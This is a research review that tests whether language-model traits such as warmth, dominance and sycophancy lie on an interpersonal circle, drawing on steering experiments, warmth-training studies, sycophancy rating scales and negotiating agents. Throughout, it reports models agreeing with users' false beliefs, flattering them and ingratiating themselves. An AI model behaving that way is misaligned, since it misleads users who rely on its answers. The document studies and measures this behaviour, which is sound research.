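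Both a circle and a straight axis imply that pushing a model away from a trait has the opposite effect of pushing it equally hard toward the trait, but measured effects are often lopsided. *Persona Vectors in Games* tested how much of $100 a model would give to another player. The model gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 when steered toward altruism. Steering it away from altruism reduced giving only slightly, and at the strongest settings increased it. Chen and colleagues had also observed that steering toward a trait usually works better than steering away from it.

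Traits that a model already shows strongly, by contrast, change little when steered up and much more when steered down. In Bhandari and colleagues' earlier study, Llama's agreeableness was 4.2 without steering, 4.5 when steered toward the trait and 1.3 when steered away. About 90% of the difference between the two steered versions came from making the model disagreeable. Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern in conscientiousness. Steering toward "dependable" raised its score only from 93.5 to 93.7, while steering away lowered it to 68.9.

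The model's defaults explain most of these cases, because steering can push a trait further against its default than it can exaggerate it. This could also reconcile Chen and colleagues' result with the others, because traits such as sycophancy and hallucination usually start low.

Bhandari and colleagues measured side effects by subtracting the ratings after negative steering from those after positive steering, so their agreeableness results mostly describe what happens when a friendly model turns hostile. A hostile model may seem less open and less conscientious, but making a friendly model slightly warmer may change those traits much less. To find out, a developer would need to compare each steered version with the unsteered model.

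### Steering two traits at once

If traits combined like directions on a circle, pushing a model equally toward two traits separated by an angle θ would change each trait by 1 + cos θ, where 1 is the change from pushing toward that trait alone. Pushes toward traits 45° apart would reinforce each other, pushes at right angles would not interfere, and opposite pushes would cancel out.

Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3 8B toward each of the 171 pairs of 19 traits, including "assertive", "sarcastic" and the Big Five. They called a pair constructive if both traits stayed strong, dominant if one stayed strong while the other weakened, and destructive if both fell more than 20 points below their scores when steered alone.

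| Outcome | Pairs | Average cosine between the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive | 64 | 0.13 |
| Dominant | 67 | −0.02 |
| Destructive | 40 | 0.24 |

The destructive pairs had the most similar vectors on average, the reverse of what a circle predicts. "Angry" and "evil" suppressed each other although both are hostile. "Evil" and "sycophantic", two of the traits in Chen and colleagues' study, also suppressed each other. A better predictor of destructive pairs was whether the unsteered model already showed either trait strongly. The 51 pairs with at least one such trait included none of the 40 destructive pairs.

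The strength of the steering may explain some of this. Zeng and colleagues applied both vectors at 2.5, the maximum strength they tested for single traits. If the vectors have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.24, adding them is equivalent to steering with one vector at a strength of 3.9. More similar vectors have a longer sum, so they are more likely to damage the text, and damaged text may express neither trait clearly. Repeating the test with the combined strength held at 2.5 would show whether similar traits really suppress each other.

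Feng and colleagues found much simpler behaviour at a lower strength. When they steered toward "inventive" and "nervous" together at a strength of 1, each trait scored within a point of the level it had reached alone. The side effect on carelessness was also the sum of the two separate side effects. Adding vectors may therefore work well for moderate changes to a few compatible traits, even if it fails when a developer pushes both traits to their limits.

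## Studies of sycophancy: a position on the circle, a separate trait or a bundle

Sycophancy is hard to place on the circle because it depends on more than an assistant's manner toward people. A friendly, deferential assistant is sycophantic if it agrees with a false statement, but not if it agrees with a true one. Under the circumplex hypothesis, sycophancy is excessive warmth combined with submissiveness, which would put it at 315°. It could instead be a separate trait with its own axis, or a bundle of behaviours with different causes and different positions.

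| | Position at 315° | Separate trait | Bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| More warmth | More sycophancy | No change | Depends on the form |
| More dominance | Less sycophancy, by the same amount | No change | Depends on the form |
| Forms such as agreement and praise | Change together | Change together | Can change separately |

Researchers have rarely tested the effect of dominance. Most of their experiments change warmth alone or compare different forms of sycophancy.

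### Training models to be warm

The strongest evidence that warmth causes sycophancy comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer without changing the facts. They trained five models, ranging from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version. The paper is the journal version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

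Warm models made more errors than the original models on all four sets of questions. The increase was 8.6 percentage points for medicine, 8.4 for common misconceptions, 5.4 for disinformation and 4.9 for trivia. To measure sycophancy, the researchers added a wrong belief to each question, such as the user's guess that London is the capital of France. The gap in error rates was then 11 points, or 12.1 if the user also expressed an emotion. It was 6.8 points when the question included neither. Warm models were therefore less accurate even without a user's belief to agree with, and the belief accounted for only about 4 of the 11 points.

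Several controls suggest that warmth itself caused the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for a drop in general knowledge in the smallest model. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors by only about 0.4 points. The researchers also trained three of the models on cold replies, which were direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Asking for warmth in a prompt, without any training, had an effect similar to that of warmth training, but weaker and less consistent.

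The experiment links warmth to sycophancy, but it does not show that they lie on a circle. If they did, any trait in the half of the circle within 90° of warmth should rise with it. Sycophancy would rise equally at 45°, where warmth combines with dominance, and at 315°, where it combines with submissiveness. The two traits would also rise together if they merely overlapped in a space with many dimensions.

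If the traits form a circle, cold training should also reduce sycophancy as much as warm training increases it. Llama 70B became more accurate after cold training, but the other two models stayed close to their original accuracy. This is weak evidence against a circle, because the cold replies were neutral rather than hostile and may have made the models only slightly colder. Many of the remaining errors also probably had nothing to do with pleasing the user.

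The models may have learned some sycophancy directly from the training text, which would explain part of its link with warmth. The rewriting instructions in the preprint called for "acknowledging and validating" users' feelings, which some researchers count as a form of sycophancy.

The measure of warmth also involves dominance. It compares a reply's probability when the speaker is a friend, lover, mentor or idol with its probability when the speaker is a stranger, enemy, examiner or dictator. Mentors have some authority too, but examiners and dictators are more commanding, so a reply could score as warmer partly by being less dominant. The trained models may therefore have moved toward 315° instead of straight toward 0°.

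Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, might avoid the problem. Cheung and Yang (2026) tried a similar approach in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. They trained models to answer disagreeable users warmly and calmly, to reduce a related side effect, greater vulnerability to harmful requests. If such training can make a model warmer without making it more sycophantic, then either sycophancy lies partly outside the plane of warmth and dominance or the new examples also make the model more assertive.

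An experiment can also vary agreement while trying to keep warmth constant. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), the chatbots had the same instructions about tone but different ones about whether to affirm the user's views. But the same tone instructions don't guarantee equally warm replies, so a test of the circle would still have to measure each version's warmth and dominance.

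### What people perceive as sycophantic

Many conversations with chatbots have no correct answer against which to check for sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) therefore ran three studies in which a total of 877 people each read one conversation and rated the chatbot. The researchers started with 30 statements and kept eight, which formed three factors. "Uncritical agreement" means supporting the user's views without questioning them. "Obsequiousness" covers excessive flattery, eagerness to please and attempts to win the user's favour. "Excitement" is enthusiasm about the user and the conversation.

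The three factors correlated with each other at 0.27 to 0.62 in the second study and 0.44 to 0.58 in the third. A one-factor model fitted significantly worse than a three-factor model, although the eight items also shared a general factor. These results support viewing sycophancy as a bundle of related behaviours more than as a single trait.

The correlations in the third study also rule out a pure circle for the three factors. If the correlations are read as cosines of angles, each pair of factors was between 55° and 64° apart, so the three directions spread out like the legs of a tripod instead of lying in a plane. The general factor could be obscuring a circle by raising all the correlations, but three factors are too few to check this, because any three vectors lie in a plane once their average is subtracted.

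Part of the link between the factors came from the experimental design. In the second and third studies, the researchers instructed some chatbots to agree and flatter, and others to challenge the user. In the second study, the two groups differed by 2.17 standard deviations in uncritical agreement and 1.85 in obsequiousness. If the groups were equal in size, those differences alone would produce a correlation of about 0.50 between the two scores. The observed correlation was 0.61, so agreement and flattery may have gone together mainly because the researchers had asked for both.

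Participants also rated the chatbot's other qualities. Each cell gives the correlations from the second and third studies:

| Perceived quality | Uncritical agreement | Obsequiousness | Excitement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.09, −0.06 | 0.45, 0.45 |
| Agreeableness | 0.48, 0.32 | 0.29, 0.04 | 0.35, 0.36 |
| Extraversion | 0.19, 0.18 | 0.20, 0.05 | 0.28, 0.20 |
| Neuroticism | −0.08, −0.07 | 0.17, 0.12 | −0.16, −0.14 |
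| Trust | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.26, −0.34 | 0.24, 0.25 |

The total sycophancy score correlated positively with empathy, agreeableness and extraversion in both studies, but obsequiousness was almost unrelated to empathy. People trusted obsequious chatbots less and excited ones more. These differences resemble an evaluative factor, with excitement at the desirable end and obsequiousness at the undesirable end. A chatbot could lower its total sycophancy score by becoming less enthusiastic, which users might see as a loss.

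The scale also leaves out insincerity, which is central to several dictionary definitions of sycophancy. Rehani and colleagues removed the items about sincerity and naturalness, which caused statistical problems and related inconsistently to the other items. This may be a sign that insincere flattery differs from other forms of sycophancy.

Model judges made the three factors look much more alike than people did. In the second study, people rated the sycophantic chatbots 0.4 points higher in excitement than the challenging ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. When GPT-4, Claude and Gemini rated the full set of 838 conversations, the differences were between 1.9 and 2.2 points. For uncritical agreement, the models' differences were 2.2 to 2.6 points, much closer to the human figure of 1.8. A halo effect may explain this pattern, so a bundle of traits could look like a single trait in an evaluation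 that relies on model judges.

### Agreement and praise inside models

Measurements inside models separate agreement from praise more clearly. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) used arithmetic problems and simple factual questions that the models could answer correctly. They varied whether the user's claim was correct and whether the response contained praise such as "You are brilliant". They then made separate vectors for agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and praise.

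In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, the directions for agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one were almost the same, with a cosine of 0.99. The cosine fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The model could therefore distinguish the two kinds of agreement, even though both repeat what the user said. Warmth and dominance do not describe this difference, so two equally warm and dominant models could still differ in how readily they accept false claims.

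The praise vector had a cosine below 0.2 with both kinds of agreement in every layer. If praise and sycophantic agreement both lay entirely in a plane at 315°, their cosine would be 1. They could still share that angle if most of each vector lay outside the plane. If each unit vector has a component of length r at that angle and the rest is unrelated, their cosine is r². A cosine of 0.2 would make r about 0.45, so a unit of extra warmth would raise each behaviour by only 0.45 × cos 45°, or 0.32.

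Steering also changed the behaviours separately. In Qwen3 30B, steering toward sycophantic agreement changed its rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, and no other behaviour changed by more than 1.0 point on average. In Llama 8B, steering toward praise changed its rate by 38.8 points, and no kind of agreement changed by more than 7.9. But replies to arithmetic questions leave little room for spontaneous praise, so the method could have missed a weak link between agreement and praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues also had no realistic test designed for praise, although their agreement vectors still worked on harder questions and in longer conversations.

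These results are consistent with the earlier studies that steered sycophancy with a single vector. If agreement and praise have perpendicular vectors of equal length, their average has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. Steering along this average would change both behaviours and make them look like one trait.

Researchers have also proposed classifications of sycophancy that do not use warmth and dominance. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes explicit from implicit sycophancy, and sycophancy about a user's views from sycophancy about the user as a person. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) proposes three types of behaviour and two further dimensions, including personalisation. These classifications may help researchers choose what to test, but they do not show how forms of sycophancy are arranged inside a model.

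### Building sycophancy from personality traits

Another approach is to treat sycophancy as a combination of more basic traits. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, made vectors for sycophancy and the six HEXACO traits in four small models, the largest with 3 billion parameters. They used 200 pairs of contrasting examples for each vector. Sycophancy was closest to extraversion and had little or no overlap with openness, conscientiousness or emotionality.

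Sycophancy also overlapped with honesty-humility, which is surprising because people high in that trait tend to avoid flattery. Jain and colleagues suggest that modesty, a narrower trait within honesty-humility, may increase sycophancy. Yet one of the five trait combinations they propose for sycophancy includes high social self-esteem, high patience and low modesty. Both ideas could be right if modest people defer sincerely and immodest people flatter strategically, but then "sycophancy" would describe at least two different things.

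The results were preliminary. Jain and colleagues had not yet tested whether adding the recipes' trait vectors made a model more sycophantic, and they planned to use more varied examples to reduce accidental overlap between traits. The link with extraversion could come from enthusiastic wording in the sycophantic examples.

### Three modes or three prompts?

The same researchers, Jain, Yost and Abdullah, later tested three versions of the idea in *Gotta Catch them all* (2026). They gave Gemma 2 9B a persona description for each mode of sycophancy, each based on a different combination of traits.

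| Mode | Recipe | Reason for agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony-seeking | gentle, flexible, dependent, less prudent | to preserve a warm relationship |
| Ingratiating | flexible, lively, less sincere | to gain approval or advantage |
| Conflict-avoiding | flexible, anxious, less prudent | to avoid disapproval or confrontation |

The model responded to 948 situations involving social pressure, such as a manager asking for approval of a misleading report. The researchers compared the three modes with a neutral persona and an explicitly unsycophantic one. GPT-4o-mini identified the right persona from the replies in 57.8% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. It recognised 72.0% of the ingratiating replies but only 18.7% of the conflict-avoiding ones. Linear probes on the model's activations distinguished the three modes and the neutral persona with 100% accuracy.

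The comparison exaggerates the difference between the model's internal state and its replies. The probes were trained on about 3,000 labelled activations, whereas the judge was a general-purpose model following a prompt. More importantly, the researchers recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model replied. Every example of a mode used the same persona description, so a probe only had to detect which description was in the prompt. Probes might have separated descriptions of a baker, a pilot and a gardener just as easily.

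To address this problem, Jain and colleagues wrote 80 situations without persona descriptions, 20 for each mode and 20 neutral. New probes distinguished the three modes in 96.7% of cases at layer 18. But each mode's situations involved a different kind of pressure. A vulnerable person sought reassurance in the harmony-seeking situations, praise or promotion was available in the ingratiating ones, and a hostile person threatened confrontation in the conflict-avoiding ones. The probes could have succeeded by detecting the kind of situation rather than the mode.

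Applying the original probes to the new situations is a better test. At layer 18 they were right 35% of the time, close to the 33% expected by chance. After the researchers standardised each set of activations to remove the general effect of having a persona, accuracy rose to 58.3% at layer 18 and 81.7% at layer 22, so each mode has something in common across the two settings. Part of it may be the subject matter, because the harmony-seeking description mentions people who are upset and the conflict-avoiding one mentions social backlash. It would help separate the mode from the prompt to write many descriptions of each mode and test the probes on descriptions and situations that do not share these themes.

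Even with these prompts, the modes were far from independent. After the researchers subtracted the neutral persona's activations, the average vectors had these cosines at layer 18:

| Modes | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony-seeking and conflict-avoiding | 0.87 | 29° |
| Harmony-seeking and ingratiating | 0.75 | 42° |
| Ingratiating and conflict-avoiding | 0.63 | 51° |

Jain and colleagues interpret the overlap as a shared direction for sycophancy, but some of it comes from subtracting the neutral persona's vector. If the vectors for the three modes and the neutral persona were unrelated and equal in length, this subtraction would still give every pair of modes a cosine of 0.5. A cosine of 0.63 is only a little higher, while 0.87 is much stronger evidence of a real similarity.

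The researchers also tried to control the modes by adding or removing the directions that distinguished them from the neutral persona. Adding eight directions to the neutral run recovered an average of 98% of the ingratiating mode's effect, 86% of the harmony-seeking mode's and 40% of the conflict-avoiding mode's. Only the first figure is reliable, because results for the other two modes varied too much between situations. Removing up to 32 directions from a sycophantic run had less than 7% of the effect of removing the layer's whole output. Jain and colleagues conclude that the model stores the modes redundantly. Another possible explanation is that later layers could still draw on the persona description, which remained in the prompt.

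### Where each form might lie

No study has measured the positions of all these forms on the interpersonal circle, but the ratings from the Social Sycophancy Scale allow a rough estimate. If extraversion and agreeableness are perpendicular axes of the circle and uncorrelated in the ratings, a factor's angle is

angle = angle of agreeableness + arctan(correlation with extraversion / correlation with agreeableness)

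In the second study, for example, uncritical agreement correlated at 0.19 with extraversion and 0.48 with agreeableness, which puts it 22° from agreeableness. The table uses two positions for agreeableness, Yik and Russell's average of 336.5° and the more rotated 300° from Markey and Markey's range. Each cell gives the estimates from the second and third studies.

| Factor | Agreeableness at 336.5° | Agreeableness at 300° |
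|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | 358°, 6° | 322°, 329° |
| Obsequiousness | 11°, no clear angle | 335°, no clear angle |
| Excitement | 15°, 6° | 339°, 329° |

Sycophancy is almost pure warmth on the first set of axes, but on the second it is warm and somewhat submissive, as the circumplex hypothesis predicts. The second set may suit these data better, because the short questionnaire measured extraversion by how outgoing or reserved the chatbot seemed, not by how assertive it was. In the second study, excitement leaned 17° further toward dominance than uncritical agreement did, but in the third it leaned no further.

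The two personality ratings explained at most about a quarter of the variation in any factor, and less than 1% for obsequiousness in the third study. Some of the unexplained variation is measurement error, but a factor could also lie mostly outside the plane. The estimates may also be biased, because one of the two agreeableness items is about the tendency to find fault with others, so a chatbot that questions the user will automatically seem less agreeable.

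The descriptions of the forms suggest a wider spread around the circle than the ratings do. Harmony-seeking agreement fits 315° well. Excitement resembles enthusiasm, which Barford and colleagues' results put near 45°. That position would fit the finding that steering Llama toward higher arousal usually made it agree more with users. Anxious deference belongs nearer 270°, because the conflict-avoiding persona gives in from fear rather than affection.

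Insincere flattery is harder to place on the circle. The ingratiating recipe combines flexibility, at roughly 315°, liveliness, at roughly 45°, and low sincerity. If honesty-humility points toward 315°, low sincerity should point toward 135°. With equal weights, flexibility and low sincerity cancel out and leave 45°. But someone who flatters only for personal advantage has a cold, calculating motive, which fits 135°. The position might therefore differ by 90° depending on whether it comes from a judge who sees only the friendly reply or from a probe that detects the motive.

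These positions are inferences from descriptions, not measurements. The cosines between the three modes are in the order they imply, with ingratiation and anxious deference furthest apart, but three pairs would fall into any given order by chance one time in six. If the positions are right and each form lies entirely in the plane, changes in warmth and dominance would have very different effects:

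| Form | Assumed angle | One unit of warmth | One unit of dominance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony-seeking agreement | 315° | +0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Excitement or ingratiating style | 45° | +0.71 | +0.71 | +1.41 |
| Anxious deference | 270° | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Calculated flattery, by motive | 135° | −0.71 | +0.71 | 0 |

Adding dominance and warmth together would therefore work only for sycophancy near 315°. It would reduce anxious deference but make the model much more effusive. A benchmark that measured only agreement might show no change, even though users would notice a large one.

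## Agents set to positions on the circle, and how to score them

To locate a form of sycophancy on the circle, researchers would need to rate a model's behaviour in every octant. Several projects use the interpersonal circle to design or rate AI agents, but most use only its two axes.

### Warmth and dominance in negotiation

The largest of these projects is a competition that Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) describe in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. They invited people from more than 40 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents, and ran all the agents on GPT-4o-mini. In the final round, each of the 197 agents negotiated with every other agent in three scenarios: the price of a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Including a preliminary round about a used table, the competition had 180,098 negotiations.

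GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for how much it emphasised warmth, and again for dominance. One of the researchers rated a fifth of the instructions too, and the two sets of ratings agreed well (intraclass correlations of 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance). The researchers then predicted each outcome from the two scores:

outcome = b₀ + b₁ × warmth + b₂ × dominance

The table multiplies their estimates by 50, to show the effect of moving an agent half the length of each scale.

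| Outcome | 50 more points of warmth | 50 more points of dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Chair: value claimed | +$3 | +$3 |
| Employment contract: points earned | +112 | +26 (not significant) |
| Rental contract: points earned | +226 | −17 (not significant) |
| Employment contract: points earned when the agents reached a deal | −33 | +28 |

Agents averaged 1,634 points in the employment negotiations and 1,900 in the rental ones, so the effect of warmth was moderate. Warmer agents scored higher because they reached more deals, although they earned slightly less in the employment negotiations that ended in a deal. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal" that was instructed to use ruthless tactics. It struggled to claim value because other agents often walked away. Warmth and dominance together explained only 0.2% to 4% of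 the variation between individual negotiations, whose results also depended on the opponent and the scenario.

Each row of the table also gives the direction on the circle in which an agent would have to move to gain most. This is about 45° for the chair, 356° for the rental contract and 140° for completed employment deals. If the traits do form a circle, calculating agents, at 135°, should have earned the most from completed employment deals. But the researchers did not rate how calculating the agents were, so they could not check this or any other prediction about traits between the axes.

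Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant interaction between warmth and dominance, and took this as a sign that the two are orthogonal. But a test for interaction checks whether the effect of one trait depends on the level of the other, not whether the traits are correlated. The width and height of a set of rectangles can be uncorrelated, but the effect of extra width on the area still depends on the height. The ratings can't settle the question either, because the researchers told GPT-4.5 in the scoring prompt that warmth and dominance were orthogonal.

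The rating scale also differs from the circle's axes. A score of 0 meant that the instructions did not emphasise warmth at all, so instructions that never mentioned manner could score the same as instructions to be hostile. On the circle, an agent with no instructions about manner belongs at the centre, while one told to be hostile belongs at the cold end.

Two of the researchers later proposed a more controlled version in *Personality engineering with AI agents*. An experimenter would assign each agent exact levels of warmth and dominance, such as 50 out of 100 for both, and vary them in small steps, rather than rate instructions that people write. The proposal points out the advantage that agents can take on combinations people rarely sustain, such as being very warm and very dominant. In Weide and colleagues' study of interpersonal problems, people's scores for warmth and dominance correlated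 at −0.31, so fewer people would score high on both than if the traits were independent.

But two separate scales describe a square, not a circle. An agent at 100 on both scales is 1.41 times as far from the midpoint as an agent at 100 on warmth and 50 on dominance. An experimenter who compares the two changes the style and the strength of the persona at once. To change only the style, the experimenter could choose an angle θ and set

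warmth = 50 + 50 cos θ, dominance = 50 + 50 sin θ

At 45°, both settings would be 85. According to the proposal, the steps may be uneven, because moving from 60 to 70 may change behaviour more or less than moving from 70 to 80.

Setting dominance and warmth separately tests whether they are useful controls, but not whether other traits lie on a circle around them. One of the proposal's suggestions comes closer to testing the circle. It is to check whether Machiavellianism, a manipulative style, affects negotiations in the same way as high dominance and low warmth, or whether a position on the circle describes only part of it.

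### A patient who changes and actors who don't

*Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* uses the same two axes to change an agent's character during a conversation. The system has five levels of warmth and five of dominance, so an agent can be in any of 25 states. Each level has a written description, which the program inserts into the model's instructions. After every message, a second model scores the user's warmth and dominance, and the program calculates how likely the agent is to move to each level:

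next level = 0.5 × current level + 0.3 × previous probabilities + 0.1 × default level + 0.1 × user's influence

Each term stands for a set of five probabilities, so the agent usually stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring level. The program calculates the two axes independently, although the researchers say it could link them.

They tested the system with 40 people, who spoke in German to a virtual patient seeking an appointment. The patient began dominant and uncooperative. The users were mostly friendly, and the patient gradually became warmer and less dominant. This pattern matches what psychologists call complementarity, in which warmth tends to invite warmth and dominance tends to invite submission. However, the program based the patient's changes on the users' scores, so those changes mainly show that the program worked. The users' behaviour is more informative. They were submissive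 at first, as the theory predicts, but most soon settled at a moderate level of dominance.

The dominance scores were also unreliable. The researchers tested several models on 109 messages that three people with a background in psychology had rated. GPT-4.1 mini, the model they used with the 40 participants, matched the human raters' dominance scores on only 7% to 10% of the messages, depending on its instructions. Guessing on a scale from 0 to 10 would match 9%. A model whose scores were always too high could rarely match the raters and still detect changes in dominance, but such low agreement makes the dominance findings hard to trust. With the longer instructions, GPT-4.1 mini's warmth scores matched the raters' on 29% of messages and were within one point on 73%.

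Even the descriptions of the levels mix the axes. The example for low dominance describes someone who is cautious and easily influenced, "but polite and cooperative". Politeness and cooperation are warm traits, so this description belongs nearer 315° than 270°. If it is at 315°, each unit the patient moves from the centre toward this level also adds 0.71 units of warmth. A patient meant to be submissive and cold would receive contradictory instructions.

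*Seamless Interaction* (Agrawal, Akinyemi and colleagues, 2025) is a Meta dataset of 4,065 hours of conversation between pairs of people, recorded to train virtual agents to move and react naturally. The researchers wrote conversation prompts for all eight octants, not only the axes, and spread them evenly over the sessions. Some prompts gave ordinary participants a topic that suited an octant, such as a time when someone criticised them unfairly. Others told actors how to behave. In one scene, an unassuming citizen (315°) questions a decisive council member (90°) about a zoning law.

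Each recording is labeled with the octant the person was told to act out, which may differ from how they actually behaved. The researchers also estimate that about 10% of the recordings are matched to the wrong prompt or have the wrong start or end time. The recordings would still make a good test, because observers who did not know the prompts could rate each person on all eight octants to see whether an actor told to be unassuming seems both warm and submissive.

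### Turning eight ratings into a position

Psychologists have a standard way to reduce eight octant ratings to a position on the circle, called the structural summary method. It fits a cosine curve to the ratings. circumplex's *Introduction to SSM Analysis*, a guide to software for the method, gives the equation

S(θ) = e + a cos(θ − δ)

Here S(θ) is the rating for the octant at angle θ. The elevation e is the average of all eight ratings. The amplitude a is the height of the curve's peak above that average, and shows how pronounced the style is. The angle δ is where the curve peaks, and shows which style it is. For eight evenly spaced octants, the best-fitting curve comes from two sums:

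X = ¼ Σ S(θ) cos θ

Y = ¼ Σ S(θ) sin θ

X is the overall warmth and Y the overall dominance. They are Leary's two scores divided by four. The amplitude is then √(X² + Y²), and δ is the direction of the point (X, Y) from the centre. The fit is the share of the variation between the eight ratings that the curve explains:

R² = 4a² / Σ (S(θ) − e)²

Suppose people read the answers of two chatbots and rate from 1 to 5 how well each octant describes each chatbot. The first chatbot is warm and slightly submissive.

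| Octant | First chatbot | Fitted curve | Second chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-agreeable (0°) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Gregarious-extraverted (45°) | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Assured-dominant (90°) | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Arrogant-calculating (135°) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Cold-hearted (180°) | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Aloof-introverted (225°) | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Unassured-submissive (270°) | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
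| Unassuming-ingenuous (315°) | 3.9 | 3.7 | 4.9 |

The first chatbot's average rating is 2.6, and its other values are

X = ¼ [3.8 − 1.5 + 0.71 × (3.0 + 3.9 − 1.5 − 2.0)] = 1.18

Y = ¼ [2.2 − 2.9 + 0.71 × (3.0 + 1.5 − 2.0 − 3.9)] = −0.42

a = √(1.18² + 0.42²) = 1.25

The point (1.18, −0.42) is 20° below the warmth axis, so δ is 340°. The squared differences between the ratings and their average add up to 6.32, which gives a fit of 4 × 1.25² / 6.32, or 0.99. The chatbot has a clear style, and its angle (340°) and distance from the center (1.25) describe that style almost perfectly.

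The second chatbot has the same elevation, warmth, dominance, amplitude and angle as the first. Its ratings on the four octants at the ends of the axes are also identical, so a study that rated only warmth, coldness, dominance and submissiveness would find no difference. But people rate it as both more modest and more calculating than the first chatbot, although these traits are opposites on the circle. It might be humble in manner while steering users toward a purchase. The squared differences now add up to 11.12, and the fit falls to 0.56.

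Therapist 2.0, an agent from the negotiation competition, shows how this could happen. According to MIT Sloan, its instructions were to build rapport above all, but also to use what it learned from listening "to get every drop of value" from the deal. MIT Sloan describes the agent as both warm and dominant, which would put it at 45°, with people who are openly friendly and outgoing. A rating for the arrogant-calculating octant might have distinguished it from them.

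Separate warmth and dominance scores already contain the amplitude and the angle, since both are calculated from X and Y, but they leave out the fit and the elevation. A high elevation means the ratings are high all round the circle, perhaps because the chatbot is expressive or the raters are generous. Scores based on X and Y cancel this out, but single ratings of warmth and dominance do not, so a generous rater could make a chatbot seem both warmer and more dominant.

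### When to leave out the angle

The second chatbot should not get an angle, because the usual rule is to interpret only the elevation when the fit is below 0.70. In circumplex, a fit from 0.70 to 0.80 counts as adequate and anything higher as good. An angle of 340° would suggest that the chatbot is gentle and harmless, but its most important feature may be the rating that the curve misses.

When the amplitude is close to zero, the angle is unreliable even if the fit is good, because the eight ratings are nearly equal and small errors can turn the peak in any direction. The guide to the circumplex R package reports simulations in which the angle for a weakly marked style had a standard error of about 50° with 100 people. Errors also inflate the amplitude, because it cannot be negative. In samples of 50 people, the amplitude averaged about 0.15 when the true value was zero, and researchers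 often call 0.15 a marked style.

The software therefore reports the angle only if the lower end of the amplitude's confidence interval is above zero by at least 0.35 times the interval's width. An interval from 0.05 to 0.45, for instance, is 0.40 wide, so its lower end would have to be at least 0.14 for the software to report an angle. In the guide's example, symptoms of obsessive–compulsive personality disorder had an amplitude of only about 0.02 among 250 students, and the software reported no angle. For a chatbot, researchers could get such an interval by repeatedly drawing random samples of its answers and recalculating the amplitude.

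The octants must also be in the right order for the kind of behaviour being rated. If ratings of chatbots put "gregarious" next to "cold", the curve is fitted to positions that do not exist. Researchers therefore need to check the order across many chatbots before reporting an angle for one of them.

### Instructions, self-descriptions and behaviour

The summary can be no better than the ratings it is based on. Those ratings can come from an agent's instructions, its description of itself or its behaviour, and these three sources can disagree. In 2025, Pengrui Han and colleagues reported in *The Personality Illusion* that language models' answers to personality questionnaires did not reliably predict their behaviour in tasks. Giving a model a persona changed its questionnaire answers in the intended direction but had little or inconsistent effect on its behaviour.

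A model's questionnaire answers could even form a better circle than its behaviour does. A model has learned from text that "gregarious" and "aloof" are opposites, so if it rates itself high on one, it will probably rate itself low on the other. Its answers could fit a cosine curve almost perfectly because they reflect the meanings of the words. Some questionnaire items make little sense for a chatbot. *Are Online Social Experiences Associated With General Interpersonal Problems?* quotes "I let other people take advantage of me too much" as an item for excessive warmth and submissiveness. An observer could instead check whether the chatbot drops a correct answer when a user objects.

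Instructions are a better guide to behaviour in some settings. In the negotiation competition, they affected behaviour for at least the two traits that the researchers scored, warmth and dominance. Agents with warmer instructions asked more questions, thanked their opponents more often and used more positive language. Agents with more dominant instructions expressed less gratitude and had longer conversations. *Personality engineering with AI agents* recommends checking each persona with questionnaires, human ratings and analysis of what the agent writes. If these disagree, the ratings of behaviour should take priority, because behaviour is what users experience.

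### An experiment to decide between the pictures

No study has yet steered language models toward traits from all around the circle and had people rate every octant. Steering experiments so far have mostly used the Big Five, and language models have judged most of the results. A better experiment would have four steps.

First, the researchers would choose 12 positions on the circle, 30° apart, using data from people. For each position, they would write a neutral description, a compliment and a criticism. At 90°, these might be "takes charge of the conversation", "assertive" and "bossy". Separate judges would score how desirable each wording sounds.

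Second, they would make a vector for each of the 36 wordings by comparing answers that show the trait with a set of neutral answers, using the same neutral set for every wording. They would then calculate the cosines between the vectors and the share of their variation that lies in a plane, and repeat both calculations with vectors made from new questions.

Third, they would steer a model with each vector while it answered the same 30 questions. The steering should be moderate, and the questions should leave room for every trait to rise or fall. Including 30 unsteered answers for comparison, this would produce 1,110 answers per model.

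Fourth, people who did not know how the researchers had steered the model would rate the answers. Each person would rate an answer on only one octant, to limit the halo effect. Three ratings per octant would total 26,640, which would take about 222 hours at 30 seconds each.

The structural summary method could then turn the eight changes from each vector into an angle and a fit. If traits lie on a circle, the model should move in the direction of steering, whatever the wording. If they are independent, only the steered octant and its opposite should change, and changes of +1 and −1 there would give a fit of only 0.50.

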